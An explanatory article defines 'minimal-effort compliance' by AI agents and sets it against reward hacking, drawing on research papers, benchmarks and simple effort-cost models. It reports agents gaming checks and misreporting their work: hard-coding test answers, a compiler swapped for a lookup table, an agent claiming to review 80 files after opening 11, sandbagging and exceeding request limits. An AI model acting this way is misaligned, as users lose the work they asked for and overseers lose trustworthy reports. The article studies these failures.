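# Minimal-effort compliance: when AI agents do just enough to pass

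## What is minimal-effort compliance?

Minimal-effort compliance is a pattern of behaviour in which an AI agent does the least work that meets a task's stated requirements. The result falls well below both what the agent could have done and what the person asking wanted.

Suppose a shop runs a program every night that reads the day's sales and prints a report. The program takes 100 minutes, and 92 of them go to a function that looks for duplicate entries by comparing every sale with every other sale. Formatting the dates takes one minute, and everything else takes seven. The owner asks an AI agent to make the program faster without changing the output or breaking the tests. The agent reads the files, rewrites four lines of the date function to remove some needless work, confirms that all the tests pass, and reports that it has sped up the program.

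The report is true. The date function now takes half a minute, so the program takes 99.5 minutes. If the agent had instead given the duplicate search a lookup table of the sales it had already seen, a standard fix, that function would have dropped to about two minutes and the whole program to ten.

### How agents work, and how they learn

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and choose its next step based on the result. The vocabulary for testing agents is fairly settled, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines it plainly. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt at a task. The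 transcript records everything the agent did and wrote during the run, while the outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

A grader is whatever scores the run. For code, it is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent can see and run the visible tests as it works, while held-out tests are hidden from it and run only after it has finished. When tests can't score the work, as with a market survey, a person or a second language model scores it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains.

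Test suites are fast, cheap and objective, as Anthropic points out, but they lack nuance. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Held-out tests guard well against an agent that fits its code to the answers it can see, but they wouldn't help the shop, because the new date function is correct on every input. The shop would need a test that times the whole program, which the owner didn't write.

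Graders matter during training as well as afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and each attempt receives a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the model's policy, meaning its tendencies to take one action or another in a given situation, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest stage in training language models. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer.

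How high is high-scoring? One common approach is to let the model's own attempts set the standard. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model answer the same question many times over (64 times in that work) and scores every answer. It then turns each reward *r* into a relative score:

(*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

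The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes every step in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward is above the group's average, which gives it a positive score, and less likely if the reward is below average, which gives it a negative one.

Suppose the shop's task were a training task, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The model makes eight attempts. Four break the sales report and fail, three tidy up the date function and pass, and one rebuilds the duplicate search and passes. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt a score of +1 and each failing one −1. Training therefore reinforces the rebuild, which saved ninety minutes, exactly as strongly as each of the tidy-ups, which saved thirty seconds.

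### A definition in four parts

A piece of work is minimal-effort compliance if all of these hold:

1. The solution is valid under the stated check.
2. It exploits no flaw in that check.
3. It falls well short of what the asker wanted.
4. The agent could have done better at reasonable cost.

The shop's case would no longer be minimal-effort compliance if one detail were different. If the agent's edit had dropped the last sale of the day from the report, the tests would have failed, and the work would simply be wrong. If the agent had copied the expected reports out of the test folder and made the program print them, the tests would have passed and the program would have finished in an instant. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring high by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the check. Some researchers use the term more broadly, to cover the date function as well. If the owner had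 only wanted tidier date handling, she would have gotten what she asked for. And if the duplicate search had been a hard research problem and the agent had worked on it for hours without progress, the half minute would mark the limit of its ability.

The conditions about what the asker wanted and what the agent could have done are difficult to judge because neither can be established from a test log. The owner wrote "faster", and 99.5 minutes is faster than 100. One has to infer from the long run time that the owner wanted to save more than thirty seconds. In other cases the inference will be less certain, and reasonable people may disagree about how much the request implied.

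We can't directly observe whether the agent could have done better, so the best evidence is usually the same model doing better on the same task, either in another run or after someone tells it to keep going. The amount of work an improvement would take also matters. If the only way to speed up the duplicate search were to spend a month rewriting a system that the shop plans to retire in the spring, stopping early would be sensible.

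"Effort" here means countable things, such as the steps an agent takes, the text it generates and the amount of code it examines or changes. The definition applies regardless of why the agent stopped where it did, even if it never noticed the better fix.

### From satisficing to "laziness"

The idea of stopping at good enough is much older than language models. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people choose when they cannot survey all their options. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that people decide how good an option ought to be, then search and take the first one that meets that standard. The textbook alternative is to keep searching until the likely gain from another look no longer justifies the effort. Simon argued that people often can't estimate that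 gain and effort in a complicated situation.

The agent in the shop satisfices in this sense, but its position differs from that of Simon's chooser in two ways. Simon's chooser sets its own bar, whereas the agent's bar comes from someone else's tests, and the owner bears the consequences if it is too low. Simon also held that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce, and he thought that in the long run this adjustment might even amount to optimal choice, once the effort of searching is counted. A fixed test suite stays equally lenient even when a large improvement would be easy to make.

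Another of Simon's ideas, subgoal identification, may fit the case better. In the 1930s he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two bodies agreed on the programme's purpose but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar for either would achieve, so each judged spending by a subordinate goal that he could see. Simon found the same habit throughout organisations, and for an AI agent "the tests pass" is a subgoal of this kind.

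People came to call chatbots that did this "lazy". *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on 1 December that entrepreneurs and technology executives had found OpenAI's best models refusing some requests, or telling users how to do the work themselves. Other users complained of incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI replied that model behaviour can be unpredictable, that it was looking into a fix, and that it had not updated the model since 11 November. OpenAI adopted the word itself in January 2024, when *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness", which it explained as the model not completing a task. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought ChatGPT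 "should now be much less lazy."

Laziness in 2023 was mostly easy to see, because a user who asked for a program and got half of one knew straight away. The term broadened once models began to work as agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, describes agentic "laziness" as stopping too early, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. To counter this, Anthropic trained the model with exact information about how much it had used of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The model learned to wrap up when space was running out and to persist when there was plenty left. Anthropic found this effective in combination with other measures, but the passage gives no figures. Of the three behaviours, cutting corners is the closest to minimal-effort compliance, but it counts only when the result is still valid.

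*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), an early attempt to measure laziness, has the same mismatch. It tested GPT-4o and a reasoning model from DeepSeek on multi-part requests. Newer models have long since overtaken both. GPT-4o covered three of five topics in the foundations of quantum mechanics. When asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, it listed five. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words, and the DeepSeek model wrote 130. No answer in the default condition met every requirement.

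All these answers broke a stated requirement, so they fail the first part of the definition. They also may not show a model saving effort, since a model can drop an item because it has too many to keep track of. Ma and Liu point out that errors compound, so a model that follows any single instruction 90% of the time would follow ten together only about 35% of the time. They cite earlier work that put GPT-4o's actual figure near 15%.

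In a second condition, the more useful part of the study, Ma and Liu told the models to be as exhaustive as possible. GPT-4o's essay grew from 326 words to 988, and the DeepSeek model's from 130 to 712. So both models could already write a longer essay, which is the kind of evidence that the fourth part of the definition needs. The evidence is weak, though, because the study used only three prompts, the second condition also made the models' word choice more random, and GPT-4o's list of challenges got slightly shorter under the new instruction. Length is also a poor measure of quality.

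*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a closer match to the shop's case, which it calls "lazy optimization". In a program for graphics processors, a model correctly speeds up a trivial operation but leaves the part that takes the most time unchanged.

Meanwhile, use of the word "lazy" kept spreading. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. She concluded that it had become lazy and, among other things, was choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes reward hacking as a sort of laziness, giving the example of a model that fabricates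 research results after being told not to. Because "laziness" can refer to anything from a short essay to invented data, the word is not much help in deciding what has gone wrong or what to do about it.

### Why nobody notices

Developers who train agents have become fairly good at spotting crude cheating. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) lists examples that a monitor reading the transcript can catch relatively easily, such as rewriting a test so that it always succeeds, hardcoding the expected answers, exiting the program before the tests can fail, and tampering with the reward itself. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu repeatedly saw a behaviour that involved none of these. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones of its own, and declare the task finished as soon as they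 passed. It left edge cases uncovered, and nothing was flagged as cheating. This is one engineer's account, without counts, so it is good evidence that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

Minimal-effort compliance matters more when people watch less closely. Someone working with a chatbot can see a thin answer and ask for more, but an agent may run for hours with nobody looking. Nolan recounts a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them.

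That case is worse than minimal-effort compliance because the report was false. It is also easier to catch in one respect, since anyone who compares the report with the log of opened files will find the lie. The shop's owner would find no such discrepancy. The agent truthfully told her that it had sped up the program, and its change is correct, passes the tests, and is a small improvement. She would have to time the program herself or ask where the hundred minutes go to discover that anything is missing.

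## How does it differ from reward hacking?

Researchers disagree about whether the shop's agent was reward hacking when it tidied the date function and stopped. Fu would say it wasn't. The coding agents that quit once their own easy tests passed looked like reward hackers to Fu at first, but they exploited no loophole. Fu calls their behaviour reward seeking, which means forming beliefs about what the grader rewards and acting on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that an agent can do either without the other.

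Yoshua Bengio describes reward hacking as a sort of laziness, which leaves room for other kinds, such as minimal-effort compliance. In the article by Nolan, he is referring to models that pick the easiest route "in spite of the rules given to them", but the shop's agent broke no rules.

Wang and Huang (2026) disagree more clearly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They count it as reward hacking when an agent puts too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, which they prove any optimised agent will do under a few general assumptions. The shop's tests didn't cover running time, so by their definition its agent was reward hacking. They use the same name for flattering the user, padding an answer and skimping on whatever nobody measures because they think all three result from optimising against an incomplete evaluation.

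Broad definitions like this are common. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types of reward hack in coding. These include tampering with tests, but also "solution quality degradation", which covers problems such as tangled code and floods of comments. When three software engineers reviewed the examples, they rejected more of those in subjective categories, such as solutions that game a complexity threshold, which suggests that people find it harder to agree that something is cheating when the evidence is poor-quality work.

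The label matters because the remedies differ. If an agent exploited a bug in the tests, the developer can fix the bug. The shop's tests had no bug, so the owner would have to decide how much speed she wants and find a way to measure it.

### What the formal definitions imply

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which is what training uses, with the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. Write *J*(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

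*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either reward doesn't count.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that a proxy can score two outcomes equally even when the owner prefers one. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values cleaning each room equally. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that never cleans the kitchen can earn the full proxy reward, yet the proxy and the owner's true reward form an unhackable pair, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner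 values twice as much. An unhackable proxy therefore guarantees that earning more proxy reward won't leave the owner worse off, but not that the robot will clean every room.

A pass bar works in a similar way. Suppose each piece of work has a quality between 0 and 1, which is also its true value, and the grader pays 1 if the quality is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Here are four policies an agent might follow:

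| Policy | Quality of its work | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.9 every time | 1 | 0.9 |
| Minimal | 0.5 every time | 1 | 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 six times in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.6 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Switching from the diligent policy to the minimal one lowers the true value from 0.9 to 0.5, but the reward stays at 1, so this pair of policies is not a violation. If each policy always delivered work of one fixed quality, the bar would never give worse work a higher reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy like this a simplification, because it erases some differences in true value but never reverses one.

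The tie is fragile, though. Suppose training also penalizes effort, for instance by penalizing long answers, and this lowers the diligent policy's reward by 0.08 and the minimal one's by 0.02. Their rewards are now 0.92 and 0.98, so the switch to minimal work raises the reward while it lowers the true value, and the pair is a violation. It remains one even if the person asking also cares about effort and we subtract the same amounts from the true values, since 0.82 is still far more than 0.48. Any extra penalty on diligence, however small, would do the same, because without it the two policies earn exactly the same reward. Farquhar and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in one of their experiments, where they took a little off the reward for long code.

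Once an agent's quality can vary, the bar is hackable even when effort carries no penalty. The all-or-nothing policy earns a reward of 0.6 and has a true value of 0.6. Switching to the minimal policy raises the reward to 1 but lowers the true value to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a proxy reward shaped like a step and a true reward shaped like a bell curve. Their agent can either stay where it is or gamble on a move that is equally likely to go left or right. Staying earns more proxy reward but less true reward than gambling.

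They also prove that almost every useful proxy is hackable. If agents can choose randomly among their actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable across all possible policies only if one of the two is constant, meaning that it ranks every policy equally. A designer can use the definition to show that some change of policy could do harm, but not to determine whether a particular agent has hacked anything.

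Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that does apply to behaviour. They begin with a reference policy, such as the model before training or ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the things the reference policy does. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference:

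*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π_reference)

In one traffic simulation, the true goal is to shorten everyone's commute and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is reasonable as long as cars drive the way people do. But self-driving cars trained only on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. The score on the true goal was about 25 times worse than under the reference policy.

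If the weak policy in the table is the reference, the bar and the true value correlate, because that policy passes only when its work is good. Training an agent from there to the minimal policy raises the true value from 0.3 to 0.5, so it isn't hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that result, since they would not necessarily call outputs that are "mediocre but not obviously bad" reward hacking. But if the reference is the all-or-nothing policy, which averages 0.6, the same work counts as hacking.

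Under this definition, an agent can hack its reward just by becoming lazier in training. A model that averaged 0.6 before training and settles at 0.5 afterwards has done so, even if nobody can find a loophole. But an agent that copies some answers from a test folder may not count as a reward hacker if it does enough real work to beat a poor reference. Laidlaw and colleagues need the definition to decide whether training did more harm than good, and it works well for that, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from doing little.

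*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a weaker term, "misspecified", that may suit the shop better. A reward is misspecified if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the best policy for that objective. The pass bar is misspecified whenever training picks the minimal-effort policy from the many that tie for top reward. The term places the fault in the reward and leaves open whether the agent cheated.

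### Repair the check or raise the bar

None of these papers gives a quick way to tell whether a finished piece of work is reward hacking or minimal-effort compliance, but a simple test that isn't taken from them captures most of the difference. If someone repairs the check so that it enforces everything the task already required, then runs the same work through it again, an exploit will fail, but minimal work will still pass because it was valid all along. Minimal work fails only if someone adds a requirement that the task didn't contain.

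If the shop's agent had made the program print reports copied from the test folder, a test with another day's sales would have exposed it. The new date function would pass such tests however many days they covered, and would fail only if the owner also required the program to finish within, say, twenty minutes.

Work can also fail a repaired check because of an ordinary mistake, so failure alone doesn't prove that the agent exploited anything. An exploit depends on the flaw in the original check. A program that prints copied reports is useful only for passing those tests, whereas a program that mishandles leap years is still a real attempt at the job.

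The repair half of this test has a precedent. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and coding tasks in which they had planted loopholes. In one version, the right answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. They labelled a response as a hack if it earned the reward only while the loophole existed, which they checked by swapping in a wrong hint or using a sound grader. The label is unusually clear because the researchers made the loopholes themselves and so knew how to repair them.

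Their method for detecting hacks is less suited to distinguishing reward hacking from minimal-effort compliance. It cuts off a model's written reasoning at various points, forces an answer, and measures how early the model could already have earned the reward. Wang and colleagues treat an early reward as a sign of hacking because it means the model needed little effort. In one of the mathematics experiments, the method identified hacks almost perfectly, while a second model that read the reasoning did much worse. The method relies on loopholes being easier than honest work, which they often are. But a minimal valid solution is also easier than a thorough one, so low effort alone can't show whether a model has exploited a loophole or found a valid solution.

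Whether a change repairs the reward or raises the bar depends on what the task required, and that is sometimes in doubt. On a generous reading, every raised bar could count as a repair. In a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, people compare pairs of attempts, and the method learns a correction wherever the reward doesn't match their preferences, mostly by lowering the reward for the attempt they liked less. Suppose the shop's owner compared the new date function with a rebuilt duplicate search. Both pass the tests and earn full marks, but she prefers the rebuild, so the method would learn to lower the reward for the date function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would call this reward repair. Under the narrower test it raises the bar, because "faster" didn't require any particular speed.

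### Harder cases

Hard-coded answers are clearly exploits because, like the copied sales reports, they fail on new inputs. Deshpande and colleagues give a related example in which an assistant meets a user's requirement by changing the timeout settings instead of making the code faster. Restoring the original limit would reveal that the code is no faster. This superficially resembles the shop's case, since both agents avoid the hard work of optimisation, but the shop's date function does make the program slightly faster.

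#### An agent that writes its own test

An experiment in *MONA* is the hardest case to classify, because Fu also uses it and draws a different lesson. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from Google, writes ten tests for a programming problem. Another model scores these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes a solution, and most of its reward for this step depends on how many of its own tests the solution passes.

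Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. In some cases all ten tests had the same right answer, so trivial code could pass them. The agent's measured reward was high, but it scored low on a good set of held-out tests. The researchers then used their own method, which trains each step only on that step's reward, so the agent no longer gained from making tests that would be easy to pass later. The measured reward was lower, but the solutions did better on the held-out tests.

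Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking because it takes at least two steps. Fu presents it as a clear example of an agent setting itself an easy check and stopping there. Fu imagines an agent that writes a test checking that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a program that returns an empty list whatever the input.

Reward hacking is the better label for the experiment as a whole. The problem statement asked for a general solution, so a repaired check would test for one, and the agent's code would fail. The simple tests on their own, however, are almost a textbook case of minimal-effort compliance. The agent was asked for ten valid tests, and the ten it wrote are valid but nearly worthless. They became part of an exploit because the agent's own code was graded on them.

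Some of Fu's own examples may also not be valid minimal work. Fu reports that the agents left edge cases uncovered and never met the real requirement. If the task required those cases to work, the agents delivered unfinished code, though Fu is right that this need not involve a loophole.

#### Partial work, honest and otherwise

An agent that fixes five of eight bugs and says it left three hasn't met the stated requirements, so this isn't minimal-effort compliance. It is hardly reward hacking either, since the agent hasn't fooled anyone. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats skipping part of a task without good reason as misaligned behaviour even when the agent admits it, but calls disclosure "substantially better". That seems right, because a user who knows about the three bugs can ask the agent to fix them or fix them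 herself.

Minimal-effort compliance comes closer to reward hacking when the agent falsely claims to have finished and the grader relies on that claim. The agent that claimed to have checked all 80 files would fail if the grader consulted the log. Sometimes the grader only needs to ask. Redwood Research finds that an agent that left work unfinished typically admits it at once when asked whether it completed the full instructions. The essay discusses overselling unfinished work separately from cheating on very hard tasks, but it treats both as signs that an agent is trying to appear successful.

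Shen (2026) shows in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* that agents can also break rules while doing more work. Shen trained a small language model on tasks where breaking a stated limit earned more than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent completed jobs using an outside service and was allowed a fixed number of requests. The reward measured real output, which rose with training, but the agent also exceeded its allowance much more often. In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the amount of actual repair fell.

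The reporting task is ordinary reward hacking, because an accurate measurement of the repair would remove the score. The agent that exceeded its allowance produced something useful without permission, whereas the shop's agent obeyed every instruction and produced very little. Breaking rules and saving effort often go together, as in Bengio's example of fabricated results, but either can happen without the other.

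#### When the agent can't or won't do better

An agent that has done its best may deliver exactly the same work as one that stopped early. In both cases, the work would still pass after the check's flaws were fixed, but would fail if the standard were raised. The best way to tell the two agents apart is again to have the agent make another attempt, knowing about the higher standard, although a single failure proves little.

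Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, complicates this because an agent that wants to conceal an ability might keep failing after the requirements get stricter. Better work on the same task in a setting where it has less reason to hold back would then be stronger evidence of its ability than its response to another demand for effort. If its original work was valid and well below its ability, it was minimal-effort compliance whatever the motive. But a motive to hide an ability is a more serious problem than a habit of stopping early, so the two call for different treatment even when they produce the same mediocre program.

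#### Vague requests and bad tests

When a request is vague, people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a repair. Suppose the shop's owner had written that the program must finish before the staff arrive, but nobody had tested for this. A timing test would then enforce an existing requirement, and a date function that left the program too slow would fail. Since she wrote only "faster", the same test adds a new requirement. If she had written "much faster", whether the test added a requirement would be a matter of judgment, but saving thirty seconds out of a hundred minutes would be hard to defend as "much faster".

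Sometimes the check is stricter than the request. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in four of these nine, Anthropic's Claude Code in three and Google's Gemini CLI in two. On the other 145 problems, each agent hard-coded answers at most about 2% of the time.

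For some of the faulty problems, the expected answer was arbitrary, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. Repairing these tests would mean accepting more answers. The hard-coded solutions would still be exploits because they don't solve the stated problem, but the developer has given the agent a strong reason to cheat. Nine problems are too few to compare the three products.

### When benchmarks count every gap as hacking

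Benchmarks need a rule that they can apply to hundreds of runs, and a common approach is to compare scores on visible and held-out tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, do this for 30 large programming tasks, which range from a parser for a simple data format to a whole operating system kernel. They define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

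and treat any gap above zero as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can select rows, join tables and group results, while a held-out test combines all three in one query.

The argument for this design is good. The written specification already says that the features must work together, so the held-out tests repair the check without adding requirements. An agent whose score falls on them has not delivered what the task required. But the lower score doesn't show whether the agent exploited a flaw, cut its work short or wasn't capable of more.

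The paper's examples vary widely, and one is a clear exploit. Codex was supposed to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it built a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the search replaced it with the table because the table had a higher visible score. Even the genuine compiler has a reward hacking gap of ten points by the paper's rule.

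In a database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share the information needed for a combined query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate reward hacking. They find that deliberate exploits are rare and that failures to make features work together are much more common, so most of the gap between visible and held-out scores comes from something other than cheating. If the agent had only needed to satisfy the visible tests, it might fairly be said to have done the minimum, but the specification required more, so the work is incomplete.

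Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of the gap comes from inability. The researchers added visible tests that combined several features, to see whether agents would do better once they had a reason to. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work when the tests required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the feature combinations in those tasks were hard to build.

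A gap can also come from overfitting, where a solution fits the examples it was built on but doesn't work on new ones. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, which they trace to a badly specified reward. They note that reward hacking can occur even when a system generalises perfectly.

In *EvilGenie*, the rate of reward hacking depends heavily on which solutions count as hacking. Gabor and colleagues count hard-coded answers but put heuristic solutions in a separate grey area, since these may be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't fully solve. For example, a heuristic solution might work on small inputs but return zero for every large one. On the 145 sound problems, Claude Code, running a 2025 model, hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time and gave heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time. Counting both as hacking would raise the rate to nearly 23%, about eleven times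 as high.

In that study, using held-out tests led to errors in both directions. Some legitimate solutions passed the visible tests but failed a single held-out one because they were too slow or missed an edge case. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed everything because the tests covered the problem poorly. Gabor and colleagues got better results by having language models read and classify the final code. *SpecBench* has larger tasks and relates its two sets of tests more carefully, so these error rates don't carry over, but the same kinds of error are possible.

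Researchers can avoid inferring hacks from scores if they design the opportunities to hack in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this by adapting text-based games so that a program can verify whether an agent has used a hack. This gives a much more reliable count of exploits, but it doesn't measure how much effort an agent puts into honest work.

The gap between visible and held-out tests doesn't detect minimal-effort compliance either. The shop's date function would pass both sets, so its gap would be zero. Under the rule in *SpecBench*, that correctly means no hacking took place, but it doesn't reflect the fact that the program still takes 99.5 minutes.

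## When does a pass-or-fail reward make the least effort the best policy?

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't by itself teach an agent to do as little as it can. The shop's tests, for example, give full marks to a program that still takes 99.5 minutes, the same as a faster one. Such a reward makes the smallest passing effort as good as any larger one, so the least effort is the best policy only if something else makes it better.

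### A model with one bar

Suppose an agent chooses how much effort *e* to put into a task, from 0 to 100, and the quality of its work is

*q* = √*e* / 10

Quality then runs from 0 to 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The grader uses a threshold reward, which pays 1 if *q* is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Each unit of effort also costs λ. This needn't mean that the agent dislikes work, since λ stands for anything in training or use that makes longer work less attractive, such as a penalty on long answers. The agent's net reward is

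(1 if *q* ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0) − λ*e*

A quality of 0.5 takes 25 units of effort. Any effort beyond that lowers the agent's net reward, since passing by more earns nothing extra. An agent that is going to fail does best to make no effort, because falling short earns nothing. The best effort is therefore either 25 units, for a net reward of 1 − 25λ, or zero, for a net reward of 0. It is 25 when λ is below 0.04 and zero when λ is above 0.04.

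So the same bar can lead one agent to do the minimum and another to give up. The best effort is 25 for any positive λ below 0.04, even at λ = 0.001, where the cost of perfect work is only a tenth of the reward. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, describes the same pattern in people. A salesperson who earns a bonus for hitting a quarterly quota has no reason to keep selling after reaching it or once it looks out of reach.

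Raising the passing threshold is therefore risky, because it can make the agent either work harder or stop working. A quality of 0.9 takes 81 units of effort. At λ = 0.005, the reward justifies that effort, and the agent does far better work than before. At λ = 0.02, the effort would subtract 1.62 from a reward of 1, so an agent that used to do passable work now does none.

If λ is exactly zero, every effort from 25 to 100 earns the same net reward of 1, so minimal effort is as good as any higher effort but no better.

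### When the agent can't be sure of passing

Agents rarely know exactly where the bar is. To add this to the model, suppose that the grader's reading of quality is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent's expected net reward becomes

Φ((*q* − 0.5) / 0.1) − λ*e*

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Work of quality 0.5 now passes only half the time. At λ = 0.005 the best effort rises from 25 to about 47, and quality rises to about 0.69. The extra 22 units cost 0.11 and lift the chance of passing from 50% to about 97%.

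Developers can create this kind of uncertainty by hiding tests or varying them from run to run. In the extreme case, they could set the passing score at random between 0 and 1 for each run. Work of quality *q* would then pass with probability *q*, so the average reward would rise steadily with quality, as it does under a graded reward.

But uncertainty also makes giving up more attractive, because the agent has to put in extra effort as a safety margin and may fail anyway. With this much noise, zero effort becomes the best choice once λ passes about 0.023, instead of 0.04. The table gives the best effort in each case.

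| Effort cost λ | Known bar at 0.5 | Known bar at 0.9 | Uncertain bar around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 25 to 100 | anything from 81 to 100 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 81 | 47 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.03 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden tests therefore suit tasks that the agent can manage comfortably, but may backfire on tasks that are barely worth the effort to it. They also lead the agent to exceed the minimum only in the qualities they measure, and the shop's tests don't measure speed.

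### What makes effort costly

The most direct effort cost is a length penalty, and companies use them on real products. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one in the training of a commercial coding agent. The penalty depends on a weighted total *x* of the text the agent generates and reads, its tool calls and its turns:

((1 + *kx*)^(1−*b*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *b*))

The constants *k* and *b* set how sharply the curve bends. One more unit of *x* adds (1 + *kx*)^−*b* to the penalty, so each extra step adds less as a run gets longer. Cursor wanted the agent to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. In the one-bar model, this curve makes giving up on long tasks less likely, but the best passing effort is still 25 under any penalty that keeps rising with effort. The company also penalized the agent for writing to-do items and leaving them unfinished, which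 discourages stopping early.

Discounting has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning can multiply a reward by a factor γ for every step before it arrives. If γ is slightly below 1, a pass after 2,000 steps is worth more than a pass after 10,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that with a pass-or-fail reward at the end, maximizing the discounted reward becomes equivalent to minimizing the length of the path as γ approaches 1. But according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount.

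Discounting has an advantage over a per-step penalty: a pass always earns some reward, since γ^25 is above zero however small γ is, while step penalties can add up to more than the whole reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model facing step penalties may end its answer early to limit the penalty instead of solving the problem. On long tasks, however, a discounted reward may be so distant that it hardly affects training.

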